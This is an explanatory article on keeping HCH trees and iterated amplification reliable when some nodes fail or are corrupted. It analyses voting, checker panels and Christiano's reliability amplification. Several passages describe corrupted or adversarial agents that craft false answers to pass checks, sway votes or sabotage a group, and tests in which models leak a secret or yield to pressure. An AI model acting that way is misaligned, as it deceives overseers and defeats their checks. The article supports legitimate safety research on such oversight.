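# Keeping an HCH tree safe when some of its nodes fail or are corrupted

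## What is an HCH tree, and how can one bad node spoil its answer?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised question-answering system made of copies of one person. The person receives a question and may ask copies of themselves smaller questions before answering. Each copy can do the same, so the work branches into a tree. The original question is at the root, and the questions at the tips of the branches are small enough for someone to answer alone. Each answer goes back to whoever asked the question. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want), proposed the idea in January 2016.

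He later republished the definition on the forum LessWrong in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to that same machine. Christiano hoped this would precisely define what a person would conclude after far more thinking than one person can do, an idea usually left vague. He called it the best specification he had and admitted that it had plenty of problems.

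In the comments under paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it pointed out that HCH is a fixed point (a machine that matches its own description) and that there may be many such fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh simply passed every question to the machine and repeated its reply, any machine would satisfy the definition. A depth limit removes this problem because the copies of Hugh at the bottom have no machine and must answer by themselves, and their answers determine what the copies above them say. The trees discussed from here on have such a limit, and a "node" is one copy working on one question.

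Christiano illustrated the process with the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The root node does not know, so it asks one copy how people measure solubility and learns that they measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. It then asks a second copy how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and a third how much sugar does.

His example stops there, but a second level is easy to add. The copy with the salt question asks one new copy how many grams dissolve in 100 millilitres (36) and another how many times 100 millilitres goes into a litre (ten). It multiplies the two answers and reports 360 grams. The copy with the sugar question does the same with 200 grams and reports two kilograms. The root divides the sugar figure by the salt figure and answers that sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

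That took eight nodes. Suppose the node with the 100-millilitre salt question replies "360" instead of "36". The node above it multiplies correctly and reports 3.6 kilograms, and the root, also reasoning correctly, concludes that salt is the more soluble of the two. The one wrong reply has reversed the final answer, even though the other seven nodes did their work properly.

### From a tree of people to a trained model

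Nobody can assemble thousands of copies of Hugh, so the practical counterpart is a training method that alternates between two steps. The first, capability amplification, combines many runs of a weak, fast agent into a stronger, slower one. A person breaks a hard question into parts, gives them to the agent and combines its answers. In Christiano's example, the agent needs one second per task and the amplified version may take a day. The second step, distillation, trains a new fast model to give the answers the amplified version would have given.

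The Go program AlphaGo Zero is a rough parallel. It searched possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network first suggested, trained the network on the results, and then searched again with the improved network.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, puts the loop in one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Here H is the human and A[n] is the model after n rounds. In every round, a human works with copies of the latest model as assistants. The first model learns to imitate a person with simple assistants, the second learns to imitate a person assisted by copies of the first, and so on. If the starting model A[0] imitates an unaided person, then A[4] stands in for an HCH tree four levels deep, although it produces its reply in a single run. Christiano and Amodei, presenting the method for OpenAI, said it was meant to train systems on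 tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly, using indirect human supervision. At that point, they had done only preliminary work on it.

Distillation saves computation but does not by itself make the nodes safer. A model that imitates a person well will also imitate how that person reacts to a threat or a trick, so an input that makes the human behave badly will tend to make the model behave badly too. The next round then builds its assistants from that model. Training can also add new faults, since no model copies its target perfectly, and methods aimed at the human's weaknesses do not fix them.

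### Mistaken nodes and corrupted nodes

The node that gave the wrong figure for salt may have misplaced a decimal point, or it may have deliberately chosen a number that would make the root's answer wrong.

A node is benign if it is not trying to cause harm. Benign nodes still make mistakes, including serious ones. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant was trying to do what his employer wanted, and better information would have prevented the mistake.

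A corrigible node tries to help the user and keep the user in control. This includes being honest, volunteering useful information, and helping others find and fix its errors. A corrupted node has stopped trying to help, either by chance or because of something it read.

In the salt question, the root gets the same false number whether the node made a mistake or was corrupted. The difference matters a great deal to anyone designing checks. A node that made a mistake will show its working truthfully when asked, and its errors are unplanned and often obvious. A corrupted node can choose the false answer most likely to pass the check and invent working to support it. A procedure that catches nine out of ten mistakes may therefore catch far fewer deliberate falsehoods.

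Corruption can be treated as a yes-or-no matter, even though people's motives come in degrees, if small deviations tend to correct themselves. Christiano first framed his argument in terms of benign agents, but said in 2017 that he should have been arguing about corrigible ones. He thought that a corrigible agent with a slightly wrong idea of what the user wants will still help the user notice and repair the error, so small deviations tend to shrink. Only a deviation large enough to stop the agent cooperating at all will last. If that is right, failures can be counted as separate events, giving a number of bad nodes in a tree of a given size. He conceded that this argument was not at all formal, and the arithmetic below depends on it.

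### Why size hurts

Suppose that each node becomes corrupted with probability *e*, independently of all the others, and that a single corrupted node anywhere is enough to ruin the final answer. One node stays sound with probability 1 − *e*. All *N* nodes stay sound with probability (1 − *e*)^*N*. The tree as a whole therefore fails with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

The textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time and makes ten decisions, any one of which can be fatal. Together, the ten decisions fail 9.6 per cent of the time, nearly ten times as often as a single decision. When *N* times *e* is small, the chance of failure is close to that product, so doubling the number of nodes roughly doubles the risk.

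Trees do not grow by doubling, though. If every node above the bottom level consults ten copies, each further level multiplies the size by about ten. A tree of depth 4 has one root, then 10, 100, 1,000 and finally 10,000 nodes at the bottom, which makes 11,111. Let each of them fail only once in 10,000 times:

| Depth | Nodes | Chance of at least one corrupted node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
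| 1 | 11 | 0.11% |
| 2 | 111 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 11,111 | 67% |
| 5 | 111,111 | over 99.99% |

At depth 4, the tree is more likely than not to contain a corrupted node, even though each individual node is very reliable. To bring that probability down to 1 per cent, each node would have to fail no more than about once in 1.1 million times. Even if nodes were a hundred times more reliable than those in the table, adding two levels of depth would cancel the improvement.

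Distillation makes this growth harder to see but doesn't stop it. The person consults only ten assistants in each round, so the work per round stays modest, but each assistant inherits the failure rate of everything it learned to imitate. If an assistant fails with probability *p* and the person fails with probability *e*, the combination fails with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*)^10. Starting from *p* = *e* and applying this four times gives 67 per cent again. This assumes that the assistants fail independently and that training passes the failure rate on unchanged. Christiano similarly warned that under naive amplification, the chance of failure can approach certainty after several rounds even if it began exponentially small.

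The assumption that any bad node is fatal is a worst case. In the solubility tree, a corrupted node that answered the question about measurement with nonsense would probably have done no damage, because the root would have noticed. A parent can ignore an odd reply or ask another copy the same question. If parents caught every bad reply from below, the tree would fail only when the root itself did, once in 10,000 times. The true chance of failure for the depth-4 tree is therefore between 0.01 and 67 per cent, depending on how far corruption passes from one node to the next and what the nodes do to stop it.

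It still makes sense to start with the worst case, because a corrupted node chooses the text of its answer, and a node higher in the tree will read that text and act on it.

### Random failure and attack

The formula also assumes that nodes fail independently. Whether they do depends on why they fail, and Christiano separated two cases.

The first is random failure, which has a small chance of affecting a node whatever it is working on. His example is that on one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible desire to watch the world burn. The day's question doesn't cause the urge, so another copy given the same question would almost certainly be fine. If each node does one day's work, the 11,111-node tree would contain at least one copy with the urge about 1.1 per cent of the time, and a million-node tree would about 63 per cent of the time.

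The second is an attack, which is an input that makes a node fail with high probability. For example, a clever argument might persuade a copy of Christiano to sabotage the group. Showing the argument to ten copies does not help, because it would probably persuade all ten. Threats and other tricks can work in the same way.

An average failure rate doesn't distinguish a node that fails at random from one that always fails on particular questions. Suppose a tester asks a node 10,000 different questions and it fails once. The node may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on every question, or it may be perfectly safe on 9,999 of them and certain to fail on the other. Asking a fresh copy the failed question would give a good answer in the first case and the same failure in the second. The two nodes are about equally safe for a user whose questions arrive at random, but the second is much more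 dangerous when an opponent chooses the questions, because the opponent will send the bad one every time.

The opponent could also be an AI system. Christiano worried that a system searching hard for whatever earns human approval would tend to find the very inputs on which human judgment fails. A tree that evaluates the results of such a search, such as arguments or plans from a more capable system, may therefore face attacks more often than it would by chance.

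Some real lapses mix the two kinds of failure. A tired person is more likely to give in to a bad argument, and a strange question may raise the odds of failure from one in a million to one in a hundred without making it likely. But the two idealised cases need different remedies, and Christiano treated them as separate problems. Reliability amplification combines agents that rarely fail into one that fails much more rarely, and the natural tools for this are repetition and voting. Security amplification uses an agent to build another for which attacks are much harder to find. His main proposal for security amplification was to split up the input so that no node reads all of it.

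Both problems start from a node that already behaves well most of the time, or on most inputs. Humans do not obviously meet that standard on everything a large tree might give them, and a model trained to imitate them would have the same gaps. The central question is whether redundancy, voting, splitting the input and answering by a second method can limit the damage without the assumption that every human node behaves well on every input.

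## How far can repetition and voting cut random failures?

The obvious remedy for random failure is to ask several copies the same question and take the majority answer. The benefit is easiest to calculate if failures are independent and each question has one correct answer, as the arithmetic questions in the solubility tree do. Questions with many good answers are harder, because copies that haven't failed may still disagree.

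Suppose three copies answer a question and each fails with probability *e*. The majority goes wrong if at least two of them fail. A given pair fails while the third copy stays sound with probability *e*²(1 − *e*), and three copies contain three such pairs. All three fail with probability *e*³. The total is

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³

For a node that fails once in 10,000 times, this comes to about 3 in 100 million. If every question in the 11,111-node tree gets such a vote, the chance that at least one vote goes wrong is about 3 in 10,000, compared with a 67 per cent chance of at least one failure without voting.

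This calculation counts the vote as lost whenever two copies fail, which is only right if they give the same wrong answer. Two people who make independent mistakes may well write different answers, such as 360 and 3.6, and a three-way split at least shows that something is wrong. Two corrupted copies could both give whichever false answer does the most damage, so for corruption it is right to count two failures as a lost vote.

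Larger panels do better. Five copies lose the vote only if at least three of them fail, which happens about 10*e*³ of the time, or once in 100 billion. Condorcet's jury theorem gives the general result that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states the theorem for panels of language models and warns that models with shared training often make the same mistake, which a bigger panel only repeats. If each voter is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong even more often than a single voter.

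### Where in the tree to vote

The option that adds the fewest nodes is to replace the root with three copies that read the same ten sub-answers. This adds two nodes but protects against the failure of only one of the original 11,111, so the chance of a wrong final answer stays at 67 per cent.

Running the whole tree three times and voting on the results takes 33,333 nodes and, in the worst case, raises the risk of failure. Each run fails 67 per cent of the time, and the formula then gives a 75 per cent chance that the vote fails. At depth 3, where a single run fails 10.5 per cent of the time, the same procedure lowers the risk to 3.1 per cent. A final vote can therefore be relied on to help only when the tree is small enough, given the reliability of its nodes, that a single run is usually right.

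A better use of 33,333 nodes is to put every question to three copies that share one set of sub-answers, each already chosen by its own vote. A wrong answer then wins the vote only if two copies fail on the same question, which gives the figure of 3 in 10,000.

If the copies share sub-answers, though, a wrong one that wins its vote reaches all three copies above, and their vote cannot correct it. The copies must also divide the question the same way, or they would have no common sub-answers to share. If a single node chooses how to divide each of the 1,111 questions above the bottom level, and a bad choice is fatal, the chance of at least one corrupted choice is 10.5 per cent, which cancels most of the gain. To avoid this, the copies would have to vote on how to divide the question as well as on how to answer it.

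Giving each voter its own subtree avoids this. Three copies answer the root question, each asks its own ten sub-questions, three copies answer each of those, and so on. The tripling compounds, so the levels contain 3, 90, 2,700, 81,000 and 2,430,000 nodes. But an error that wins a vote reaches only one voter on the level above, and the other two can outvote it. The chance of a wrong final answer is about 3 in 100 million and hardly changes with extra depth.

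| Arrangement | Nodes at work | Chance of a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| No voting | 11,111 | 67% |
| Three copies of the root only | 11,113 | 67% |
| Whole tree run three times | 33,333 | 75% |
| Three voters per question, shared sub-answers | 33,333 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Five voters per question, shared sub-answers | 55,555 | 1 in 9 million |
| Three voters per question, separate subtrees | 2,513,793 | 1 in 33 million |

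The figures for shared sub-answers depend on each question being divided soundly. If it is, five voters are nearly as reliable as separate subtrees, with about a forty-fifth of the work, and seven are more reliable. Separate subtrees are therefore inefficient against purely random failure, but they catch faults in what the voters would otherwise share.

Distillation greatly reduces the computation that repetition and voting need. In each round of training, the person can run the latest assistant three times on every sub-question, which means 30 runs instead of ten. Each run stands in for a whole subtree, so the work triples once per round instead of tripling again at every level of the tree. Repetition only helps if the trained model's failures vary from run to run, because a fault that training has built into the model will appear in all three runs.

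### Voting when the vote counter can fail

The calculations so far assume that vote counting never fails. If a person reads the three answers and reports the majority, that person is also a node, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of failing as any other, and adding more voters doesn't reduce that chance.

John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, published in 1956) analyzes machines in which every part can fail, including the parts that correct errors. The machines consist of switches connected by wires that are either on or off. A majority gate, a switch with three inputs, corrects errors by passing on the signal that most of its inputs carry. Von Neumann assumed that each gate fails independently with probability *e*, though he said that dependent failures would be a good deal more realistic.

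Let *q* be the probability that each input is wrong. Most of the inputs are then wrong with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which we can call *M*. The output is wrong in two cases. Either the gate works and the inputs mislead it, with probability (1 − *e*)*M*, or the inputs are right and the gate fails, with probability *e*(1 − *M*). Adding the two gives the error after one layer of voting:

*q*′ = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

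The outputs of three such gates can feed another gate, and the formula then applies again. With gates that fail 1 per cent of the time and inputs that are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the error falls to 3.7 per cent after one layer, 1.4 after two and 1.06 after three, and settles at about 1.03. For small *e*, it settles near *e* + 3*e*², slightly above the failure rate of a single gate. More layers cannot remove this remaining error, because the last gate can fail even when its inputs are correct.

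With worse gates, the process stops working altogether. An error of one half means that the output is no better than a coin toss, so write *q* as ½ − *d*, where *d* is the margin over chance. The formula turns into

*d*′ = (1 − 2*e*)(1.5*d* − 2*d*³)

When *d* is small, the cubed term hardly matters, and each layer multiplies the margin by 1.5(1 − 2*e*), which is greater than 1 only if *e* is less than 1/6. Below this threshold, a small margin grows with each layer until the error rate reaches its floor, while above it even a large margin shrinks toward zero.

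Hajek and Weller (1991) proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that no three-input gate tolerates a higher failure rate than a majority gate. Their formulas are networks in which each gate's output goes to exactly one other gate, which makes them trees like HCH. If gates fail with probability 1/6 or more, the error of any such tree approaches one half as the number of variables in the function grows. Below 1/6, a suitable tree can compute any yes-or-no function with an error that stays under one half by a fixed margin.

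Hajek and Weller's positive result requires gates that fail with exactly the stated probability *e*, which they called "reliably unreliable". If *e* is only an upper limit, the best guarantee they could cite applied to failure rates below about 8.4 per cent. Human nodes fall into this second case, since people find some questions harder than others and so their failure rates vary. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, extended von Neumann's analysis to majority gates with any number of inputs and found a similar threshold.

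A node that fails once in 10,000 times is far below any of these thresholds, so the more serious limit is the floor, which would leave the voted tree no more reliable than one node. Counting the votes with an ordinary computer program removes this floor. The program fails so rarely that *e* drops out of the formula, and the error after a vote is just 3*q*² − 2*q*³. Three rounds of voting reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, then 0.23 per cent, then 0.0016 per cent, and further rounds can reduce it as far as needed. The root question must also go to several copies, and the program must return their majority answer directly to the user.

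To count votes, the program has to recognise when two answers are the same. That is easy for "360" and "360", harder for "360 grams" and "0.36 kilograms", and very hard for two paragraphs of advice. If a person or a language model decides which answers match, the counting can fail again, and the floor on the failure rate returns.

Even when votes are counted perfectly, the version with separate subtrees has a failure threshold. Each voter relies on ten sub-answers, and in the worst case an error in any one of them makes the voter wrong. A voter's chance of being wrong is therefore roughly its own failure rate plus ten times the error rate of a vote on the level below. With three voters per question, this chance stays bounded as the tree gets deeper only if nodes fail less than about 0.85 per cent of the time. Von Neumann's first general construction had a similar limit, 0.73 per cent, because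 gates that do useful work also combine different pieces of information, so their input errors add up.

That construction roughly tripled the number of components for every step of depth. At 160 steps it would have needed about 2 × 10^76 components, which von Neumann noted was more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe. He preferred to replace each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and to count the bundle as "on" if at least 93 per cent of its wires were on, so that no single gate could spoil the output. With gates that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, bundles of 5,000 wires reduce the chance of a malfunction to a few in a million, and bundles of 20,000 reduce it to less than one in 10^18. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology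 of his day.

### A million steps without an error

Language models now make it practical to ask millions of small questions and vote on each one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When earlier researchers asked leading models to write out whole solutions, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

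Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy was to move the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed order if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position. The next call received this output but none of the reasoning behind it.

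They did not use a panel of fixed size to choose each move. They kept asking for further answers until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. To see how well this works, suppose that each call is right with probability *p* and that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer finishes *k* ahead, with *j* wrong votes and *j* + *k* right ones. Its probability is *p*^(*j*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*j*. Swapping right and wrong votes produces a mirror sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*j*+*k*). Dividing one by the other gives (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*, whatever *j* is. Those are therefore the overall odds in favour of the right answer, and its probability of winning is

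1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If the model is right 99 per cent of the time, the odds that a single answer is correct are 99 to 1, and each additional vote in the leading answer's margin multiplies those odds by 99.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 |

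A perfect run would happen about a third of the time with a lead of three votes, and about 99 per cent of the time with a lead of four. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

The rule also saves work by taking extra votes only on moves where the answers differ. At 99 per cent accuracy, a lead of four takes 4.1 calls per move on average, while a fixed panel would need nine voters to be about as reliable. In the 11,111-node HCH tree, a lead of two would cut the risk to about 1 in 9,000 for just over twice the original work. That is a lower risk than three-way majority voting would give, for two-thirds of the work.

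Voting depends on small steps. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves, a model with 99 per cent accuracy per move would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and collecting enough matching correct answers would be prohibitively expensive. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, it grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

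Before counting votes, they also discarded as suspicious any response that was longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or broke the required format. The model was wrong about once in 1,000 times when its responses were short, but about one time in ten when they went past 700 tokens. Long responses were too rare to change the average error rate much, but discarding them mattered because they tended to cluster on the same moves. If failures had been independent, at most one or two moves should have had both of their first two votes wrong. Without the filter, many more did.

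For the full run they chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. The o3-mini reasoning model made the fewest errors in their tests, but they estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would be by far the cheapest commercial model once they included the cost of voting. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. They required the winning answer to lead by three votes, which took more than 3.1 million calls, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

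Move 10,241 came close to going wrong and needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In both wrong candidates among the sample responses, the model overlooked a stack of smaller disks on the destination peg and moved disk 13 there. The candidates differed only in how the resulting position was written, which split the wrong vote between them. The right answer pulled ahead and kept gaining when the researchers later drew more samples. But something about that position repeatedly led the model to the same misreading, so this was not the kind of random error that the formula describes.

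### What the puzzle made easy

The experiment is good evidence that voting on small steps can turn a fairly reliable component into an extremely reliable process. But its task met nearly every condition in the mathematics. Each move had one right answer, a program could compare answers exactly, and the moves were about equally difficult. The researchers could compute the correct answers in advance, so they could measure the model's accuracy before choosing *k*. They also supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to break the problem up, as the nodes in an HCH tree must do thousands of times.

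Meyerson and colleagues made the same distinction between following a plan and devising one, and ran a small experiment on devising plans. Models split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, split those again to a fixed depth, solved the pieces and combined the results. At each stage, other model calls voted for the best of several candidates. As the number of votes increased, the system reached a perfect score on products of two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent on six-digit numbers. This is much closer to HCH than the puzzle is, because the work forms a tree and the models choose the sub-questions. But there are well-known ways to split up a multiplication problem, and the researchers described the results as preliminary.

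*LEAD* (2026) later tested the assumption that steps are about equally hard. It used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of counters swap places by sliding and jumping, and in which most errors fall on a few difficult moves. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, requiring a lead of three votes stopped working at puzzle size 12. A method that looked a few moves ahead and combined evidence across steps got past that point.

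The formula for the lead rule explains the breakdown. Suppose a model is right 99.9 per cent of the time on every move except one, where it is right only 40 per cent of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy on that move to 23 per cent, and a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2 per cent. For voting to work, the right answer therefore has to be the most likely one at every step.

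An error can also make later errors more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 6,967 mistakes by AI agents working on software, computer use and scientific tasks. One wrong step made the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, and after their first mistake the agents recovered in only 30.5 per cent of runs. Those agents carried their history forward, whereas Meyerson and colleagues limited this effect by giving each new call only the last move and the current position. An HCH node has less protection, because it reads whatever its sub-nodes wrote.

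*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) connects the million-step result to the layer-by-layer recursion that von Neumann used, with voting at each step keeping the error near zero at any depth. That analysis covers checks that never give a wrong verdict, though they may give none. Repeated sampling doesn't guarantee that, so the paper claims only that the million-step result resembles the recursion in structure.

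### One generator and several checkers

All of these schemes need voters who produce the same answer. If a node has to write a letter or propose a plan, sound copies will rarely match word for word, so there may be no majority. Instead, one copy can write the answer and others can vote on whether it is acceptable, since a program can count yes and no votes whatever the answer looks like.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) analyses such a system. A generator proposes an answer, and *n* independent checkers each approve or reject it. If at least *k* approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and the generator starts again.

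Let *b* be the share of proposed answers that are bad. Let *G* and *B* be the probabilities that a good answer and a bad answer, respectively, get at least *k* approvals. The share of bad answers among those released is

*bB* / (*bB* + (1 − *b*)*G*)

Checkers only need to approve good answers somewhat more often than bad ones. Suppose each checker approves 90 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of bad ones, and half the proposals are bad. With one checker, a quarter of the released answers are bad. With five checkers who must all approve, about 0.4 per cent are bad, but the generator has to try more often because the five checkers also reject about 41 per cent of the good answers.

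Watts and Sokol tried the method on two tasks. In one, GPT-4o mini solved an algebra problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. The checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence could not sway them. In the other task, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 had instructions to keep a passcode secret, and one prompt made it reveal information about the code in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers, the share of bad answers among 1,000 released fell from 62 to 15.6 per cent on the algebra task and from 22 to 3.2 per cent on the passcode task.

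The paper gives the threshold in both tests as four approvals out of six, but its figures suggest it was three. With the approval rates that Watts and Sokol measured, the formula predicts that 3.7 per cent of released algebra answers would be bad with a threshold of four, and 15.4 per cent with a threshold of three. For the passcode, the predictions are 0.35 per cent with four and 2.2 per cent with three. The published predictions and results fit the lower threshold in both tests, so actually requiring four approvals would probably have done considerably better.

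More checkers should reduce the failure rate further. Watts and Sokol calculated that, with well-chosen values of *n* and *k*, failures fall exponentially as spending rises. Their more cautious estimate was that a failure rate of one in a trillion would require about 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer for the algebra problem and 160 times for the passcode. These estimates are based on only 100 sampled answers for one task and 50 for the other. Samples that small can easily miss a rare bad answer that checkers tend to approve, and such answers matter most at very low failure rates.

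Watts and Sokol's proof requires the answer with the highest approval rate to be safe. Good answers need not be common, and the checkers need not be especially accurate. But the condition fails if, for example, checkers approve the best safe answer 95 per cent of the time and one unsafe answer 98 per cent of the time. Suppose the generator produces that unsafe answer a thousandth as often as the safe one. If every checker must approve, a panel of 100 releases about one unsafe answer for every 45 safe ones. With a panel of 300, unsafe answers outnumber safe ones by about 11 to 1. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible answers is astronomically large.

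## What changes when the voters are people who deliberate?

The checkers in Watts and Sokol's system judged an answer without interacting with whoever wrote it. In Christiano's method for reliability amplification, published in October 2016, three agents discuss the question, each propose an action, and vote on the proposals. An action can be an answer, a plan or the next move in a longer task.

Christiano described agents in terms of policies. A policy specifies what the agent would do in response to anything it might see. Because the same person may behave differently on different days, sampling an agent means drawing a policy at random from some distribution. He called that distribution *e*-close to benign if some wholly benign distribution is within total variation distance *e* of it. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign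 to the same event.

In his simplified picture, the draw produces a benign agent with probability 1 − *e* and an adversarial one (corrupted, in the terms used so far) with probability *e*. The draw happens before the agent sees the question and determines everything the agent will do, so a corrupted agent may behave perfectly for a while if that serves its purpose. A benign policy has to be benign on every input, so the definition excludes any argument or trick that would corrupt all three agents at once.

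The task is to take agents that are *e*-close to benign and build one that is *d*-close, with *d* much smaller than *e*, while keeping roughly the same capability. The builder may run many copies but must finish within a time limit, such as a day.

### Three agents and a vote

Christiano's procedure for a single decision is short:

1. Sample three agents independently.
2. Let them talk for a while.
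3. Have each agent propose an action.
4. Let each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
5. Choose the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

With agents that fail once in 10,000 times, the possible panels are as follows:

| Corrupted agents | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | A benign action |
| One | 0.03% | Depends on whether the two sound agents recognise good proposals |
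| Two or three | 3 in 100 million | Failure |

How much the method achieves depends on what happens in panels with one corrupted agent. If the agents gave up and picked a proposal at random, the corrupted one would win a third of the time. Such panels occur with probability about 3*e*, so the risk would be *e*, the same as for a single agent. If the two sound agents always recognised each other's proposals, only the last row would matter, and the risk would fall to about 3*e*², as in a three-way majority vote.

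Real agents would do something in between. Christiano hoped that any clear advantage over guessing would lower the risk, and that repeating the procedure could then lower it greatly. A small model shows that whether this works depends on how the agents vote.

Suppose A and B are sound and C is corrupted. A and B each approve their own proposal and whichever of the other two looks better, and each picks the other sound proposal with probability *s*. C approves only its own. If A and B both pick C's proposal, it wins outright, which happens with probability (1 − *s*)². If exactly one of them picks C's proposal, it ties with a sound one and wins half the time, which adds *s*(1 − *s*). In total, C's proposal wins with probability 1 − *s*.

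Both A and B can approve C's proposal, but C approves neither of theirs. If A and B are guessing, C therefore wins half the time, which is worse than choosing at random. Voting helps only if A and B choose correctly more than two-thirds of the time.

This problem goes away if agents can't approve their own proposals. Each agent votes for one of the other two, so C has to support A or B. C's proposal wins if both sound agents pick it. If only one does, there is an even chance of a three-way tie, and in all other cases C loses. C's chance of winning is therefore (1 − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*)/3, which is exactly one-third when A and B guess and falls as their judgment improves.

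| How often A and B choose correctly | Risk if agents approve their own proposals | Risk if they may not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5*e* | *e* |
| 60% | 1.2*e* | 0.72*e* |
| 75% | 0.75*e* | 0.38*e* |
| 90% | 0.3*e* | 0.12*e* |
| 99% | 0.03*e* | 0.01*e* |

These figures exclude the risk of roughly 3*e*² from panels with two or more corrupted agents. At 90 per cent accuracy without self-approval, running three panels (nine agents in total) and voting again on their proposals would reduce the risk to about 0.014*e*, if the sound panels were just as good at recognising each other.

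General theorems on approval voting depend on a similar comparison. According to *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), Everaere and colleagues extended Condorcet's jury theorem to approval voting in 2010, assuming that voters are more likely to approve the correct option than any wrong one. In the first version of the ballot above, a sound proposal receives 1 + *s* approvals on average and the corrupted one 3 − 2*s*. The sound proposal averages more approvals only when *s* is greater than two-thirds, the same threshold as before.

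Karge and Rudolph (2022) allowed for voters of very different competence, including malicious ones, and calculated how many voters are enough for a given level of confidence. They also showed that adding voters does not always improve accuracy in this setting, so one part of Condorcet's theorem can fail. A guarantee for a large crowd may therefore be of little use for a panel of three. Their theorem is also about finding the one true answer, and many questions in an HCH tree do not have one.

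In Christiano's scheme, *s* also has to describe performance against an opponent, because C chooses which bad action to propose and can argue for it during the discussion.

### Good answers that do not match

In an example from *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter of the CeSIA textbook, three instances of a language model diagnose the same patient. Majority voting suits that task, but three doctors asked for a treatment plan might give three different plans, all good, and then there would be no majority.

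In Christiano's example, an agent picks at random among 100 answers, 99 of them good and one bad. He argued that if agents with good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, no procedure can reduce the error below 1 per cent.

Waiting for two copies to agree doesn't help. Out of 10,000 pairs, both copies give the bad answer in 1 and the same good answer in 99, so 1 per cent of the answers they agree on are bad, the same as for a single copy. Requiring three or thirty copies to match gives the same result. Agreement is good evidence in an arithmetic problem because sound copies converge on one number while independent mistakes scatter. Here, sound copies spread across many good answers, each only as likely as the bad one.

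The agents can do better only if they can judge answers they didn't think of themselves. If sound agents prefer each other's answers to the bad one 90 per cent of the time, the panel without self-approval would cut the error rate from 1 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. Christiano therefore treated some ability to reach consensus as a necessary assumption. He said his original problem, stated without such assumptions, would prove impossible once someone formalised it.

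This is a weakness, but it doesn't seem fatal for the work people ordinarily delegate. Someone who would have written a letter differently can usually tell whether a colleague's version is polite and accurate. Judging an answer gets harder when its quality depends on reasoning that only its author has done, which may happen near the top of a large tree.

### One much cleverer agent

Christiano also assumed that the three agents have roughly equal abilities. He imagined a distribution that usually produces a friendly human and occasionally a malicious superintelligence. In a discussion with two humans, the superintelligence would probably determine the outcome despite being outnumbered. He doubted that any scheme could handle this.

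A clever adversary can do damage without getting its own proposal adopted. Suppose A and B offer two sensible plans, one of which contains a flaw that neither of them can see. C, the adversary, sees the flaw and votes for that plan. If C were no cleverer than A and B, they could offset its influence by favouring the better plan, but here they cannot tell which plan is better.

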